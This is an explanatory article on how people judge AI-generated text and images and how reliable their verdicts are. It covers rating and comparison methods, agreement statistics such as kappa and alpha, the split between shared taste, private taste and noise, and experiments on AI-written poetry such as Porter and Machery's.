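# Human judges of AI-generated work: why their verdicts are subjective, biased, unreliable and hard to scale, and what more capable models change

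## What are human judges asked to do, and how is their judging measured?

In human evaluation, people judge what a generative model has produced. A generative model is a program that learns from existing text, pictures or other material and makes new material of the same kind: a poem on request, a description of a photograph, a picture of a suspect's face from a witness's memory, or directions across a city. Much of this output can't be checked against a known correct answer, so researchers and companies ask human judges, or raters, to rate, compare or classify it. Judges may be experts, who have special training in the kind of work they are judging, or lay people, who don't. Gatt and Krahmer (2018), in *Survey of the State of the Art in Natural Language Generation*, noted that researchers often recruit judges through online platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small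 tasks for small sums.

### Why a poem has no answer key

A computer can mark sums by comparing each answer with the correct one, but a request for a caption or a poem about rain has no single right answer. Gatt and Krahmer describe the range of possible outputs as open-ended even for one system and one input. A text by a human writer doesn't settle what the output should have been, either. In one of their cases, readers preferred a program's weather forecasts to those of professional forecasters, whose choice of words varied for no apparent reason.

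Researchers first tried to avoid this by scoring outputs on their resemblance to reference texts written by people. Word-overlap scores such as BLEU, which came from machine translation, count the words and runs of words that an output shares with the references. These scores can favour a false output over a true one that uses different words. Suppose the reference caption for a picture is "A dog leaps over a fallen log". The caption "The puppy is jumping across a tree trunk" is true but shares only one word with it, while "A dog sleeps under a fallen log" is false but shares five words out of seven. *Navigational Instruction Generation as Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Neural Machine Translation* (2016), on programs that write walking directions, also objected that BLEU gives a low score to correct directions in different words.

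*Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG* (Novikova, Dušek and colleagues, 2017) compared 21 automatic scores with human ratings of short computer-written texts about restaurants and hotels. Three online workers rated each text on six-point scales. No automatic score reached even a moderate correlation with the human ratings of individual sentences. When used to predict which of two sentences people had rated higher (ties allowed), the word-based scores were right between 31% and 50% of the time, compared with 25% to 45% for a random number. The scores did better when averaged over a whole system, and also on bad sentences. Correlations ran from 0.3 to 0.5 for texts that people had rated as uninformative, but barely reached 0.2 for average and good texts. So overlap scores are least useful on competent output, which is what current models mostly produce.

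*Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019), which analyzed a contest between text generators, also found correlations below 0.2 between overlap scores and human verdicts on quality and naturalness. Gatt and Krahmer describe a captioning contest in which some systems beat the human captions on automatic scores, but none did when people judged.

The complaint against overlap scores is somewhat circular, because they are faulted for disagreeing with people who also disagree with each other. The judges in Novikova and colleagues' experiment agreed only moderately (0.45 on a scale where 1 is perfect), and erratic ratings lower any correlation with them. Some of the scores' weak correlation with human ratings may therefore be due to the judges, though hardly all of it. The field adopted human verdicts as its reference standard anyway. *Text Generation* (2024),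 a systematic review, calls human evaluation the standard and the most reliable approach for subjective qualities. Overlap scores are inexpensive, however, and *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation* (2024) found them still predominant among automatic measures.

### Four ways of asking

The most popular set-up has been the **rating scale**, on which a judge gives an output a number, say from 1 to 5, for its overall quality or for one dimension such as fluency or accuracy. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) cites a count in which 82 of 147 studies of generated text (56%) used Likert scales, the ordered scales familiar from questionnaires. *TextCanvasBench* (2026), a test of image generators on pictures that must contain long passages of text, is a current example. Its judges saw the full request and the list of required words. Each of the 900 images received three independent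 ratings on each of four dimensions, for a total of 10,800 scores.

The numbers on such a scale have no fixed meaning. One judge may give a 3 to a text that another would give a 4. Gatt and Krahmer point out that a judge who has given one text the lowest mark cannot score a worse one any lower.

In **pairwise comparison**, the judge sees two outputs for the same request and picks the better one instead of giving each a number. On LMArena, a public website that took the name Arena in January 2026, a visitor types a request, two unnamed models answer side by side, and the visitor votes. Gatt and Krahmer describe an experiment in which comparisons were more sensitive than ratings to differences between systems, and varied less from one judge to the next. But a comparison only ranks the outputs, and one wins even if both are terrible. *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020) points out that comparisons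 give no sense of absolute quality.

In a third kind of study, judges **guess whether a person or a machine made the work**. This is a version of the Turing test, and researchers have tried it on cryptic crossword clues, for example. If half the items come from machines, random guessing is right about half the time, so a score near 50% means that the judges cannot tell the difference. The score doesn't measure quality, since a program that perfectly imitated a mediocre poet would also pass. In a less demanding variant, judges decide only whether an item belongs to its genre. In a study that Gatt and Krahmer recount, 120 children aged 8 to 11 heard riddles from joke books, riddles from a program called JAPE, and some non-jokes. They recognised the program's riddles as jokes. They found the human riddles funnier in general, although their favourite riddle was one of JAPE's.

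Finally, researchers can have people **use the output for a task** and record the results. In the GIVE Challenge, players followed computer-written instructions through a virtual world while the organisers logged whether they succeeded and how long they took. This is an outcome check, which tests an output by what happens when someone uses it, so the person doesn't need to have an opinion about the text.

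Outcome checks are hard to arrange. Researchers ran one away from the ward for BT-45, a program that summarised the records of newborn babies in intensive care. Doctors and nurses read its summaries and chose what to do, and the researchers compared their choices with those of senior specialists, so the answer key was itself a set of expert judgments. BT-45's successor ran on a ward with live patients, where a task of that kind would have been unethical, so the researchers went back to asking nurses whether the summaries were accurate, understandable and useful.

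### Where the verdicts go

Research papers use many of these verdicts as evidence that a new system beats an old one. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) counted 1,891 papers published in computational linguistics venues between 2023 and 2025 that dealt with long generated texts and used human evaluation.

Others feed public leaderboards such as Arena, which by June 2026 had collected more than 82 million votes and had over 10 million monthly users. Arena ranks AI models using the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength and sets the chance that A beats B at e^a / (e^a + e^b), where a and b are their strengths. The AI models are ranked by the strengths that best fit the recorded wins and losses.

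The same votes also help train models. In October 2026 Arena described using 5 million of them to improve image generators, one of which then rose to second place on Arena's leaderboard. For text, the usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that human judges prefer. A quirk in the judging can therefore distort the published results and also shape the next model.

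### What could prove a judge wrong

How much trust a verdict deserves depends partly on whether it can be checked against something other than another verdict. Verdicts on poems, captions, facial composites and routes differ greatly in this respect.

Anyone can count a poem's syllables or check whether it rhymes, but whether it is moving depends on readers' opinions. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) make the general point in *Position* that abstract qualities have no directly observable labels, agreed by everyone, against which to test a measurement. An image caption can be partly checked against the picture. Anyone can see whether the picture contains a dog, but looking at it doesn't settle which details the caption should have mentioned.

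A facial composite can be checked objectively against the real suspect's face, but in police work this has to wait until after an arrest. Until then, the composite can be compared only with the witness's memory. An experimenter can avoid the delay by choosing the face in advance and keeping a photograph of it.

Of these outputs, route directions can be checked most thoroughly, because researchers can see whether a traveller arrives and measure the time and distance. *Generating Vision-Language Navigation Instructions Incorporated Fine-Grained Alignment Annotations* (2025) lists the usual measures for software that follows directions: whether it stops within 3 metres of the target, how far away it ends up, how long its path was, and a combined score that is lower if it arrives by a detour. Zhao, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *On the Evaluation of Vision-and-Language Navigation Instructions*,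 applied measures like these to people. Their 37 participants made 11,886 attempts to follow written directions through photographed interiors. The researchers also timed each attempt, tracked how much the participant looked around, and asked for a rating from 1 to 5 of how free of mistakes the directions were. They added these measures because people can reach the goal on poor directions by trying harder, so arrival alone is not enough to show that the directions were good.

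### Reliability, validity, bias and noise

Reliability is the extent to which other judges, or the same judges on another day, would reach the same verdict. Validity is the extent to which the verdict measures the quality it is meant to measure. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, treat reliability as a precondition of validity, because if judges contradict each other, either some of them are wrong or the categories do not suit the material. Reliability does not guarantee validity, since two judges can share a prejudice and both be wrong.

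Judges can agree completely and still be wrong. Suppose ten judges sort twenty sets of walking directions into good and bad by how clearly they read, without walking the routes, and all ten produce the same two piles. Someone then walks the routes and finds that every set in the good pile leads to a locked gate, while every set in the bad pile, though clumsily written, gets the walker there. If the judges had been sorting poems, there would have been no such test, and they would have had no reason to doubt their verdicts.

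Arena's votes are a milder case from practice. In July 2026 Arena had software agents check more than 2 million factual claims from models' answers, and found only a weak correlation between how much people preferred a model and how accurate it was. A long answer full of factual claims can look thorough and win the vote even if some of the claims are false. Voters were only asked to pick the better response, so this finding makes the votes a bad measure of accuracy but not necessarily of preference. Because a verdict can be valid for one use and not another, Wallach and colleagues want researchers to re-examine validity whenever they use a measure in a new context.

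Both bias and noise can distort judges' verdicts. Bias is systematic error caused by something that should not count, such as judges scoring poems higher for being long. Noise is unsystematic variation, such as a judge giving the same poem a 3 on Monday and a 4 on Thursday. Averaging the verdicts of more judges reduces noise. If their errors are independent, the average of 100 verdicts has a tenth of the random error of a single verdict, but any bias that all the judges share is not reduced. Some of the variation between judges may also come from honest differences in taste, which are neither bias nor noise.

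### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure of reliability is the share of items on which two judges agree. It is misleading because even judges who pay no attention will agree some of the time. Artstein gives an extreme example in which two people search a text of about 19,000 words for a rare kind of phrase, and each marks 200 words. If they mark completely different words, they still agree on the 98% of the text that neither marked.

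Cohen's kappa corrects for this. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, gives the formula:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The numerator is how far the judges' agreement exceeded chance, and the denominator is the most it could have exceeded chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at chance level, and a negative value means the judges agreed less than chance would predict.

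Suppose two judges compare 100 pairs of poems and pick the same winner in 60. If each judge picks the left-hand poem half the time, then by chance both would pick left in 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of the pairs and both would pick right in another 0.25, so chance agreement is 0.50. Kappa is then (0.60 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.20, which means the judges reached a fifth of the possible agreement beyond chance. For Artstein's two searchers, kappa is just below zero.

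Chance agreement also depends on how lopsided the verdicts are, and this matters more as models get better. Artstein and Poesio work through a case where 95% of items fall into one category. If that category is "acceptable", two judges who each approve 95% of outputs at random will agree on 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, of them. An observed agreement of 90% would be slightly worse than chance. But James warns that kappa, which corrects for chance, can be low on lopsided data even when the judges agree on nearly everything, so a low value there is weak evidence of careless judging.

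Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance, but it is calculated from disagreement rather than agreement. It can handle any number of judges, missing verdicts, and ordered scales, where a 4 against a 5 counts as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. Raw agreement can be much higher than alpha. In *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), people classified research papers by what the papers disclosed about their annotators. Their classifications matched exactly 79.2% of the time, but alpha was 0.585.

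Whether 0.585 is good enough is a matter of convention. A widely used 1977 scale by the statisticians Landis and Koch labels values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", but James notes that such thresholds are not universally accepted. In the sample of papers that *Illusions of the Gold Standard* examined by hand, about 55% did not report how strongly their judges agreed, and only about 35% of the rest reached moderate agreement or better.

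## When judges disagree, is it error or taste?

Judges may disagree because they were careless, which makes their ratings poor evidence of anything, or because they paid close attention and liked different things, which makes the ratings good evidence of their differing preferences. Agreement statistics such as kappa and alpha are low in both cases, so a researcher has to analyze the ratings in more detail to find the cause.

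### Four parts of a rating

Suppose Ana gives a poem 6 out of 7, when the average over all poems and all judges is 4. Most readers may like this poem, which is its shared quality. Ana may mark everything generously, which is a matter of her severity. She may have a liking for this poem that other readers lack, perhaps because it describes the coast where she grew up, and that is private taste. Or she may have been in a good mood that morning, which is noise. Her rating is then a sum:

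6 = 4 (overall average) + 0.5 (shared quality) + 0.5 (severity) + 0.7 (private taste) + 0.3 (noise)

With many poems and many judges, a researcher can estimate how much each part varies. If the parts are independent, their variances add up to the total variance of the ratings, so the researcher can express each one as a percentage of the total.

Shared quality is easy to estimate from the poem's average rating across all judges, and severity from Ana's average across all poems. Subtracting both leaves 1.0 point specific to Ana and this poem. No statistical method can divide that point into 0.7 of taste and 0.3 of noise from a single rating, because a lasting preference and a passing mood affect the rating in the same way. To separate them, Ana has to rate the poem again, after long enough to forget her first answer. The part of the point that persists over many such repeats is taste, and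 the rest is noise.

The split isn't perfect. A judge who remembers her old scores will look more consistent than she is, and one who has changed her mind will look noisy. Severity is ambiguous too. *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces* points out that a judge with a high average may use the scale more generously or may like more of what she rates. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) adds the case of a judge who finds two options equally reasonable but has to pick one. She may well pick the other next time, and a retest will count the change as noise even though she paid full attention.

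When people compare AI answers, the noise in their judgments can be large. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. Both answers in a pair came from the same model (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5). Three days later, ten of the participants judged 75 pairs again. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The rate was 74% when their first preference had been strong and 59% when it had been slight.

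If each person has a settled preference in every pair, and every verdict has the same chance of going against it, then a repeat rate of 68% means that one verdict in five is wrong (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). Two judges with identical tastes would therefore also disagree on about a third of the pairs. This is a rough estimate, because the repeat rate comes from only ten people.

### How much taste do people share?

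Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, used the retest design on paintings and faces. Their 95 judges were women aged 19 to 33, mostly psychology students in Vienna. Each rated 100 abstract paintings for liking and 100 men's faces for attractiveness, and rated them all again a week later. Half of the judges had instructions to follow their own taste, and their ratings split like this (small differences between the two sessions make up the rest):

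| Part of the rating | Abstract paintings | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Shared quality | 15.9% | 44.7% |
| Private taste | 46.5% | 25.7% |
| Severity | 13.2% | 9.9% |
| Noise | 22.6% | 18.2% |

For the paintings, private taste accounted for about three times as much of the variance in ratings as shared quality did, and twice as much as noise. Two judges' ratings correlated at only about 0.2, while one judge's ratings a week apart correlated at 0.71. So most of the disagreement was preference that held steady for a week. Telling judges to be objective evidently doesn't do much. The other half of the judges were told to ignore their own taste and rate as people in general would, but private taste still made up 38% of the variance for paintings, and noise rose to 31%.

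The split also depends on what judges are asked. In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, people's ratings of a face's gender correlated at 0.87 with their own earlier ratings and at 0.79 with other people's, so nearly all of what was stable in their ratings was shared. For how dominant a face looked, the figures were 0.62 and 0.37. Similarly, *Individual Ratings of Vividness Predict Aesthetic Appeal in Poetry* (Belfi, Vessel and Starr, 2017) found that readers of haiku and sonnets disagreed strongly about which poems were appealing but generally agreed about whether a poem's emotional tone was positive or negative. Even readers who notice the same qualities may weigh them differently. *Different routes to liking* found that readers whose liking for a story depended heavily on how interesting they found it tended to care less about whether it was sad.

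Agreement also depends on how much the material varies in quality. Suppose that shared quality has a variance of 1 and that taste and noise together also have a variance of 1, so shared quality is 50% of the total. If the same judges then rate a set of poems whose quality varies half as widely, the variance of shared quality falls to 0.25 and its share to 0.25 / 1.25, or 20%. *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* reports that Hönekopp, the psychologist who introduced the method, found that about half of the stable variation in ratings of facial attractiveness was shared, but that the figure depended considerably on how varied the faces were. If models' outputs become uniformly competent, agreement between judges will fall for this reason alone.

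It may also explain some of the conflicting results on poetry. *On Elementary Affective Decisions* recounts how the critic I. A. Richards had about 100 literature students write down their impressions of 13 poems. He concluded, without doing any statistics, that he had received a hundred different verdicts. A later reanalysis and two new studies of the same poems found significant agreement on 37 of 40 scales, and very high agreement on liking. Richards had picked poems of differing quality, which makes agreement easier.

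Professionally published books vary less, at least in competence. *Are some books better than others?* (Rosenbusch and Korthals, 2025) analysed 566,121 Goodreads ratings that 67,012 readers gave to 49,674 books. Differences between books explained 3.5% of the variance in ratings, while differences in readers' average generosity explained 30.3%. Practised reviewers agreed somewhat more, with differences between books explaining 7.7%. The paper concludes that readers should give no weight to a stranger's opinion when choosing a book.

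That claim goes further than their numbers support. The 30.3% reflects severity, or how freely a reader gives stars, rather than which books that reader prefers. The remaining two-thirds of the variance mixes taste with noise, and nobody can separate the two without repeat ratings. Readers also choose their own books, mostly ones they expect to like, which hides differences that would appear if everyone read every book.

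### What averaging removes

When every judge rates every item, severity drops out of the comparison, because a harsh judge lowers every item's average by the same amount. Let *s* be the share of the remaining variance that is shared quality. The mean of *k* judges then has a reliability of

reliability = s / (s + (1 − s) / k)

which is also the correlation to expect between that mean and the mean of another panel of the same size. If shared quality is 20% of the variance and the rest is taste and noise, one judge's reliability is 0.20. Ten judges reach 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.08) = 0.71, and forty reach 0.91. If different judges rate different items, severity doesn't cancel, and an item can do well because it happened to get the generous judges.

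The formula closely fits the data on paintings. Excluding differences in judges' severity, shared quality accounted for about 19% of the variance in Leder and colleagues' ratings. With the 47 or 48 judges in the own-taste group, the formula gives a reliability of about 0.92. Leder and colleagues reported 0.92, even though any two judges barely agreed.

Averaging people's ratings removes noise, but it also removes private taste. In *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure*, people rated the beauty of a set of images. When the researchers split the participants at random into two halves, the halves' average ratings correlated at 0.976, while the ratings of two individuals correlated at 0.40 on average. The average was therefore extremely reliable but a mediocre guide to what any one person found beautiful.

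An average rating can be reliable without matching any judge's preferences. Suppose half of a panel loves formal verse and gives a sonnet 7, a free-verse poem 2 and a greeting-card rhyme 5. The other half gives the sonnet 2, the free-verse poem 7 and the rhyme 5. The averages are 4.5, 4.5 and 5, so the rhyme wins although no judge put it first, and it would win again with any other large panel from the same population. A model trained on these averages would learn to write greeting-card rhymes. In pairwise comparison, each pair of poems splits the panel evenly, so the poems would tie on a leaderboard and the judges would look indifferent, although each has a strong favourite.

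### Is low agreement a fault in the data?

Researchers have traditionally treated disagreement as error. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised alpha, advised them to discard data with agreement below 0.67. Amidei, Piwek and Willis (2019), in *Agreement is overrated*, surveyed 135 papers with human evaluations from ten years of conferences on text generation. Only 24 reported agreement. In those, Cohen's kappa averaged 0.40 and Krippendorff's alpha averaged 0.62, which is below his threshold for keeping the data.

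Amidei and colleagues think the rule suits tasks with a right answer, such as labelling parts of speech, but is wrong for this work. How fluent or useful a text seems depends on the reader's knowledge, schooling and preconceptions about language, so two readers who differ may both be right. If researchers insist on agreement, they risk teaching developers to ignore real differences between the people who will read the output. Amidei and colleagues propose reporting correlation as well as agreement, to show whether judges' scores rise and fall together even when one judge marks lower than another.

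Its best example is a set of 5,822 image captions that three experts scored from 1 to 4. Kappa was 0.52, which fails Krippendorff's test, but Gamma, a rank correlation, was 0.98. When the experts disagreed, the second consistently scored higher than the first, and the third higher than the second. Gamma ignores ties, which are common on a four-point scale, so 0.98 overstates the agreement, but discarding these ratings would still have been a mistake.

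But this supports a narrower claim than the paper makes. Three experts who differ in severity have only used the scale differently, not read the captions differently. To show that readers' interpretations vary, the researchers would have needed retests, which they recommend but didn't run.

Differences in how harshly raters score can be enough to produce a low agreement score. In *Too Late to Prune* (2026), four raters scored teams' proposals. The raters' average scores ranged from 3.05 to 5.36, and alpha, the measure of agreement, was close to zero, yet their scores for the teams correlated at 0.35 to 0.55. Because every rater scored every proposal, the differences in harshness did not affect how the teams ranked.

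Correlation has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't show whether one judge gives higher marks overall than another. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), AI models marked student essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The models' marks correlated about equally well with human marks (0.47 to 0.56), but one model averaged 30 points above the human markers and another 189 points below. With a fixed pass mark, the choice of model would affect who passes, and the same would be true of human markers who differed in this way.

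Sometimes the data really are bad. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) reanalysed ratings of 1,600 summaries, written by 16 systems from the same 100 articles. The choice of system explained 30% of the variance in experts' ratings of coherence. In crowd workers' ratings it explained 0.6%, less than the 0.9% expected if the ratings were shuffled at random. The workers' ratings did differ from article to article, so they were responding to something that all 16 summaries of an article had in common. It is hard to defend their disagreement with the experts as a legitimate difference in how people read.

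Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, argue that whether disagreement is error depends on the task. If people are counting how often a name occurs in a document, disagreement is error. If they are classifying pictures, good instructions settle most cases, but some pictures remain ambiguous. If they are deciding whether a text is sexist, they draw on their own beliefs and experience, so researchers should keep the disagreement as information, though some of it will still come from tiredness or unclear instructions. Kraus and Kroll also warn against pursuing agreement for its own sake. They retell the story of UCLA researchers who worked hard to get high agreement on violence in television programmes, and ended up with *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

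This scheme helps a researcher decide what to expect, but it doesn't measure anything. In the paper's case study, 80 people judged whether 50 questions called for a subjective or value-based answer, and alpha was 0.21. The researchers averaged the answers to each question and used the averages to choose between two content filters. With about 16 answers per question, the averages would have a reliability of roughly 0.81, so they were probably sound for that purpose. But averaging removed the disagreement that the researchers had argued was a signal, and without retests they couldn't know how much of it was signal.

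Experts disagree too. In *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026), specialists with at least five years' experience scored about 300 product ideas that AI systems had developed from patents, on dimensions such as innovativeness and market size. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was often near zero and ranged from −0.28 to 0.48. The researchers argue that this isn't random noise. Their stronger evidence is that an expert's earlier scores help to predict the same expert's later ones, which could not happen if the disagreement were all noise. They also note that the experts agreed more about which ideas belonged in the top half than about exact scores, but that comparison is shaky because the two measures have different baselines. The top-half measure divides the number of ideas that both experts chose by the number that either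 chose, so two experts choosing at random would get about 0.33, whereas random scoring gives an alpha of 0.

### Who the judges are

Some of the stable differences between judges follow from their backgrounds. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 people in the US and UK talk to pairs of unnamed models, drawn from 28, and choose the better one. A model's rank within a demographic group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places for age groups, 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK it came second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

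Ranks exaggerate such differences when models are close together, and many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable. Each group's ranking also came from only about 2,000 comparisons, so chance alone would move some models up or down. But the groups were similar in size, so chance should affect age, politics and ethnicity about equally, and the larger figure for age is probably real. The authors work for Prolific, which supplies study participants and so has an interest in showing that it matters who takes part.

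Culture and language can also affect verdicts. *Aesthetic Preferences for Eastern and Western Traditional Visual Art* found that Chinese and Western viewers valued the two painting traditions differently, though both preferred landscapes to pictures of people. In a pilot by Amidei and colleagues, three native English speakers ranked the fluency of computer-written questions in perfectly consistent order, while the correlation among four proficient non-native speakers was only 0.27. The pilot used just ten questions, so this result is at most suggestive.

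Judges may also disagree because they imagine different uses for the same thing. *Understanding Subjectivity through the Lens of Motivational Context in Model-Generated Image Satisfaction* (Dutta, Chen and colleagues, 2024) asked people to rate AI-generated images as phone backgrounds, presentation slides or T-shirt designs. Agreement was lowest for phone backgrounds, at 0.35, and highest for T-shirts, at 0.45. The study had only nine judges, and different people rated a given image for different uses, so it can't cleanly separate the effect of the use from that of the person.

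Recruiting a panel that mirrors the population helps avoid mistaking one group's preferences for everyone's, but most differences in private taste are probably between people in the same group. The students in Vienna were demographically almost identical, yet their private taste in paintings still outweighed their shared taste by three to one.

### One model per judge

If people differ in stable ways, one could predict each judge's verdicts separately instead of pooling them. By the Vienna figures, with severity set aside, knowing the panel's true average for every abstract painting could explain about 19% of the variance in one judge's ratings. Also knowing that judge's private taste perfectly could raise this to about 73%. For faces, the figures are 50% and 79%.

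Hirota and colleagues tried this with AI judges. They gave a model up to nine scored ideas as examples, either from the expert whose scores it had to predict (the personal version) or from other experts. The personal version usually predicted better. Some of that gain may come from learning how harsh the expert is. In one case, both versions described an idea in much the same way, but one gave it a 2, as the expert had, and the other a 4. Comparing which ideas score in the top half removes the effect of harshness, because the cutoff is each expert's own median. On that measure, the personal version did better on five of six dimensions and worse on innovativeness. The largest gain was on technical validity, where overlap with the expert rose from 0.59 to 0.71. A repeat with GPT-5 mini gave mixed results, with clear gains on user need and market size, no gain on innovativeness and a loss on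 competitive advantage.

Nine examples are easy to collect, but measuring a judge precisely takes far more. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) estimated how strongly individual raters respond to a note's quality on Community Notes, where X users rate notes added to posts. When the researchers split each rater's ratings randomly in half, the estimates from the two halves correlated at 0.89 for people with at least 500 ratings, but much less for people with few. Most paid judges never rate that many items in one study.

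Knowing facts about a user is no substitute for having their ratings. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, users compared pairs of answers, one of which drew on facts about them. When the model had ordinary instructions, users preferred the personalised answer 39% of the time and the plain one 42%. When it was told to personalise wherever possible, they preferred the personalised answer 35% of the time and the plain one 49%.

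Even a perfect model of a judge would copy her biases along with her tastes, so if Ana overrates long poems, her model will too. Anyone who publishes a single ranking must still decide how much each judge's preferences should count. And if a dataset records which answer won but not who chose it, nobody can separate the judges' preferences later.

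## What do readers' verdicts on AI poems and prose show?

The best-known experiment on AI poetry used judges who seldom read poems. Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-Generated Poetry Is Indistinguishable from Human-Written Poetry and Is Rated More Favorably*, found that people in the United States judged ChatGPT's poems to be human-written slightly more often than they did poems by well-known poets, and liked ChatGPT's poems better. Newspapers reported that people preferred AI's verse to Shakespeare's. Other researchers have since run similar tests in Czech and Hebrew. Trained writers who judged AI prose, however, at first reached nearly the opposite verdict from the lay readers.

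### Ten poets and their imitations

Porter and Machery took five poems by each of ten English-language poets, from Geoffrey Chaucer to the living American poet Dorothea Lasky. They left out each poet's ten most popular poems and any poem of 30 lines or more. They then asked ChatGPT 3.5 for short poems in the style of each poet and kept the first five results for each, good or bad.

In the first study, 1,634 people each read ten poems, five by one poet and five AI imitations of that poet, and guessed whether a person or an AI had written each one. They were right 46.6% of the time. Chance would give 50%, and over 16,340 guesses the 3.4-point shortfall is too large to be luck, so readers had a slight tendency to guess wrong. The five poems they least often took for human work were all by human poets. Readers agreed with one another barely more than they would have by chance (kappa = 0.005),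 so one reader's guess about a poem was almost no help in predicting another's. Confident readers did slightly worse than hesitant ones. People with more experience of poetry did no better, but the sample was poorly suited to testing this, since 90% of the readers read poetry a few times a year or less.

In the second study, 696 people rated ten of the poems, five human and five AI, on 14 qualities using seven-point scales. The AI poems scored 1.05 points higher for overall quality, and every AI poem outscored every human one. Their lead was largest for rhythm (1.17 points), and originality was the only quality with no clear difference. The ratings for the 14 qualities correlated at 0.77 on average, so a reader who liked a poem tended to rate it higher on everything, and the results aren't 14 separate findings.

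Ten poems is also a small sample, however many people read them. If the two kinds were equally good, a clean sweep either way would happen about once in 126 such contests, so a fluke is unlikely. But the result covers only ChatGPT's imitations and the lesser-known work of ten particular poets, which makes it much narrower than a comparison of AI and human poetry in general.

Porter and Machery explain both results by how easy the AI poems are to understand. T. S. Eliot's "The Boston Evening Transcript", one of the real poems, satirises a defunct newspaper and mentions a 17th-century French moralist. The imitations are plainly about subjects such as sadness or the beauty of nature. When readers in the first study explained their guesses, they wrote something like "doesn't make sense" 144 times about human poems and 29 times about AI poems. Porter and Machery argue that lay readers like the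 poems they can follow, and that because these readers expect to like human poems more than AI ones, they take their own liking as a sign that a person wrote the poem. The ratings support this, since the AI poems no longer had any advantage in passing for human once Porter and Machery allowed for how highly each reader had rated each poem.

### What an AI label does

The second study also varied what it told readers about who wrote the poems. One group saw every poem credited to a named poet, a second saw every poem credited to an AI program, and a third saw no credit. The same poems scored 0.81 points lower for overall quality when credited to an AI program than when credited to a poet. Porter and Machery assigned readers to the groups at random, so the labels must have caused the difference.

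The size of the effect is harder to interpret because, as Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) point out in *Beauty Is Human*, the human label also named a known poet. Some of the 0.81 points may reflect respect for Shakespeare or Dickinson rather than dislike of machines. The label also mattered less than the poems did. If the two effects add up, correctly labelled AI poems would still score about a quarter of a point higher than correctly labelled human poems.

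The label effect is a bias if judges are supposed to assess only the words on the page, since the words don't change with the label. But a reader may value a poem of mourning partly because somebody was grieving, and for that reader the label is relevant information. A researcher who wants a verdict on the text should hide who wrote it, but a publisher who wants to know what people will buy probably should not.

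### Could readers have told the poems apart?

In *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, the computer scientist Davis (2024) went through all fifty imitations and found no original thought, metaphor or phrase, with one arguable exception. An imitation of Allen Ginsberg praises art as a beacon of hope "That helps us to cope and to cope". Davis also found that one imitation of Chaucer was simply the opening of the *Canterbury Tales*, and that the other poems used very few forms. Of those 49, 47 alternate stressed and unstressed syllables, and all but six use the simplest rhyme schemes.

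He therefore proposed a rule. Attribute a poem to ChatGPT if it is a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet, or a set of four-line stanzas that rhyme AABB or ABAB. The rule is right for about 88% of the AI poems and 88% of the human ones. Davis wrote it after seeing the poems, which flatters it, but it also correctly passes 85% of the 702 poems in an anthology of human verse. (It fails badly on Shakespeare, whose five real sonnets it attributes to ChatGPT.)

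So the poems could be told apart, but the readers didn't know what to look for. They had no examples to learn from, and many of them seem to have had the wrong idea of what AI verse was like. In Porter and Machery's data, readers leaned towards calling a poem human if all its lines rhymed, but 89% of the AI poems rhymed throughout, compared with 40% of the human ones. Davis expects that readers would score very high if they first saw five examples of each kind, though he didn't test this. The Chaucer passage is a smaller flaw. In the experiment, "human" counted as the wrong answer for it, but the passage accounted for only about 1% of the guesses, so correcting the error could raise overall accuracy to 47.6% at most.

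Davis accepts the explanation that lay readers prefer accessible poems, but he objects that Porter and Machery chose difficult poets, few of whom wrote for a mass audience. Longfellow, Kipling or Robert Frost might have done better. Comparing easy imitations with hard originals can't show whether lay readers prefer AI poems or just easy ones. Separating the two would require running the experiment with human poems that are as easy to follow as ChatGPT's.

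Davis was judging poems from a model that is now several generations old, but there is some evidence that newer models still have a narrow range. Biswas, Tabassum and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Human-Likeness in AI Generated Poetry*, collected 1,513 poems by 11 human authors and had three open models each write about as many in the same authors' styles. Excluding common function words, the human poems contained 13,574 different words. Llama 3.3 wrote over 50% more text but used only 5,868 different words, and even the most varied model, Qwen 3, used 8,480. Eleven people will naturally have a wider vocabulary than one writer, but each model had examples from all eleven to imitate.

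### Other poems, other languages

Marklová, Vinš and colleagues (2025), in *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?*, summarise older studies of GPT-2, an early language model, in which readers identified the author correctly between 50% and 66% of the time and generally rated human poems higher. In one of these studies, readers could recognise GPT-2's poems when the researchers picked them at random, but not when a person had chosen the best ones. In a study of Japanese haiku, AI poems produced with human help scored highest, while unselected AI haiku tied with human ones.

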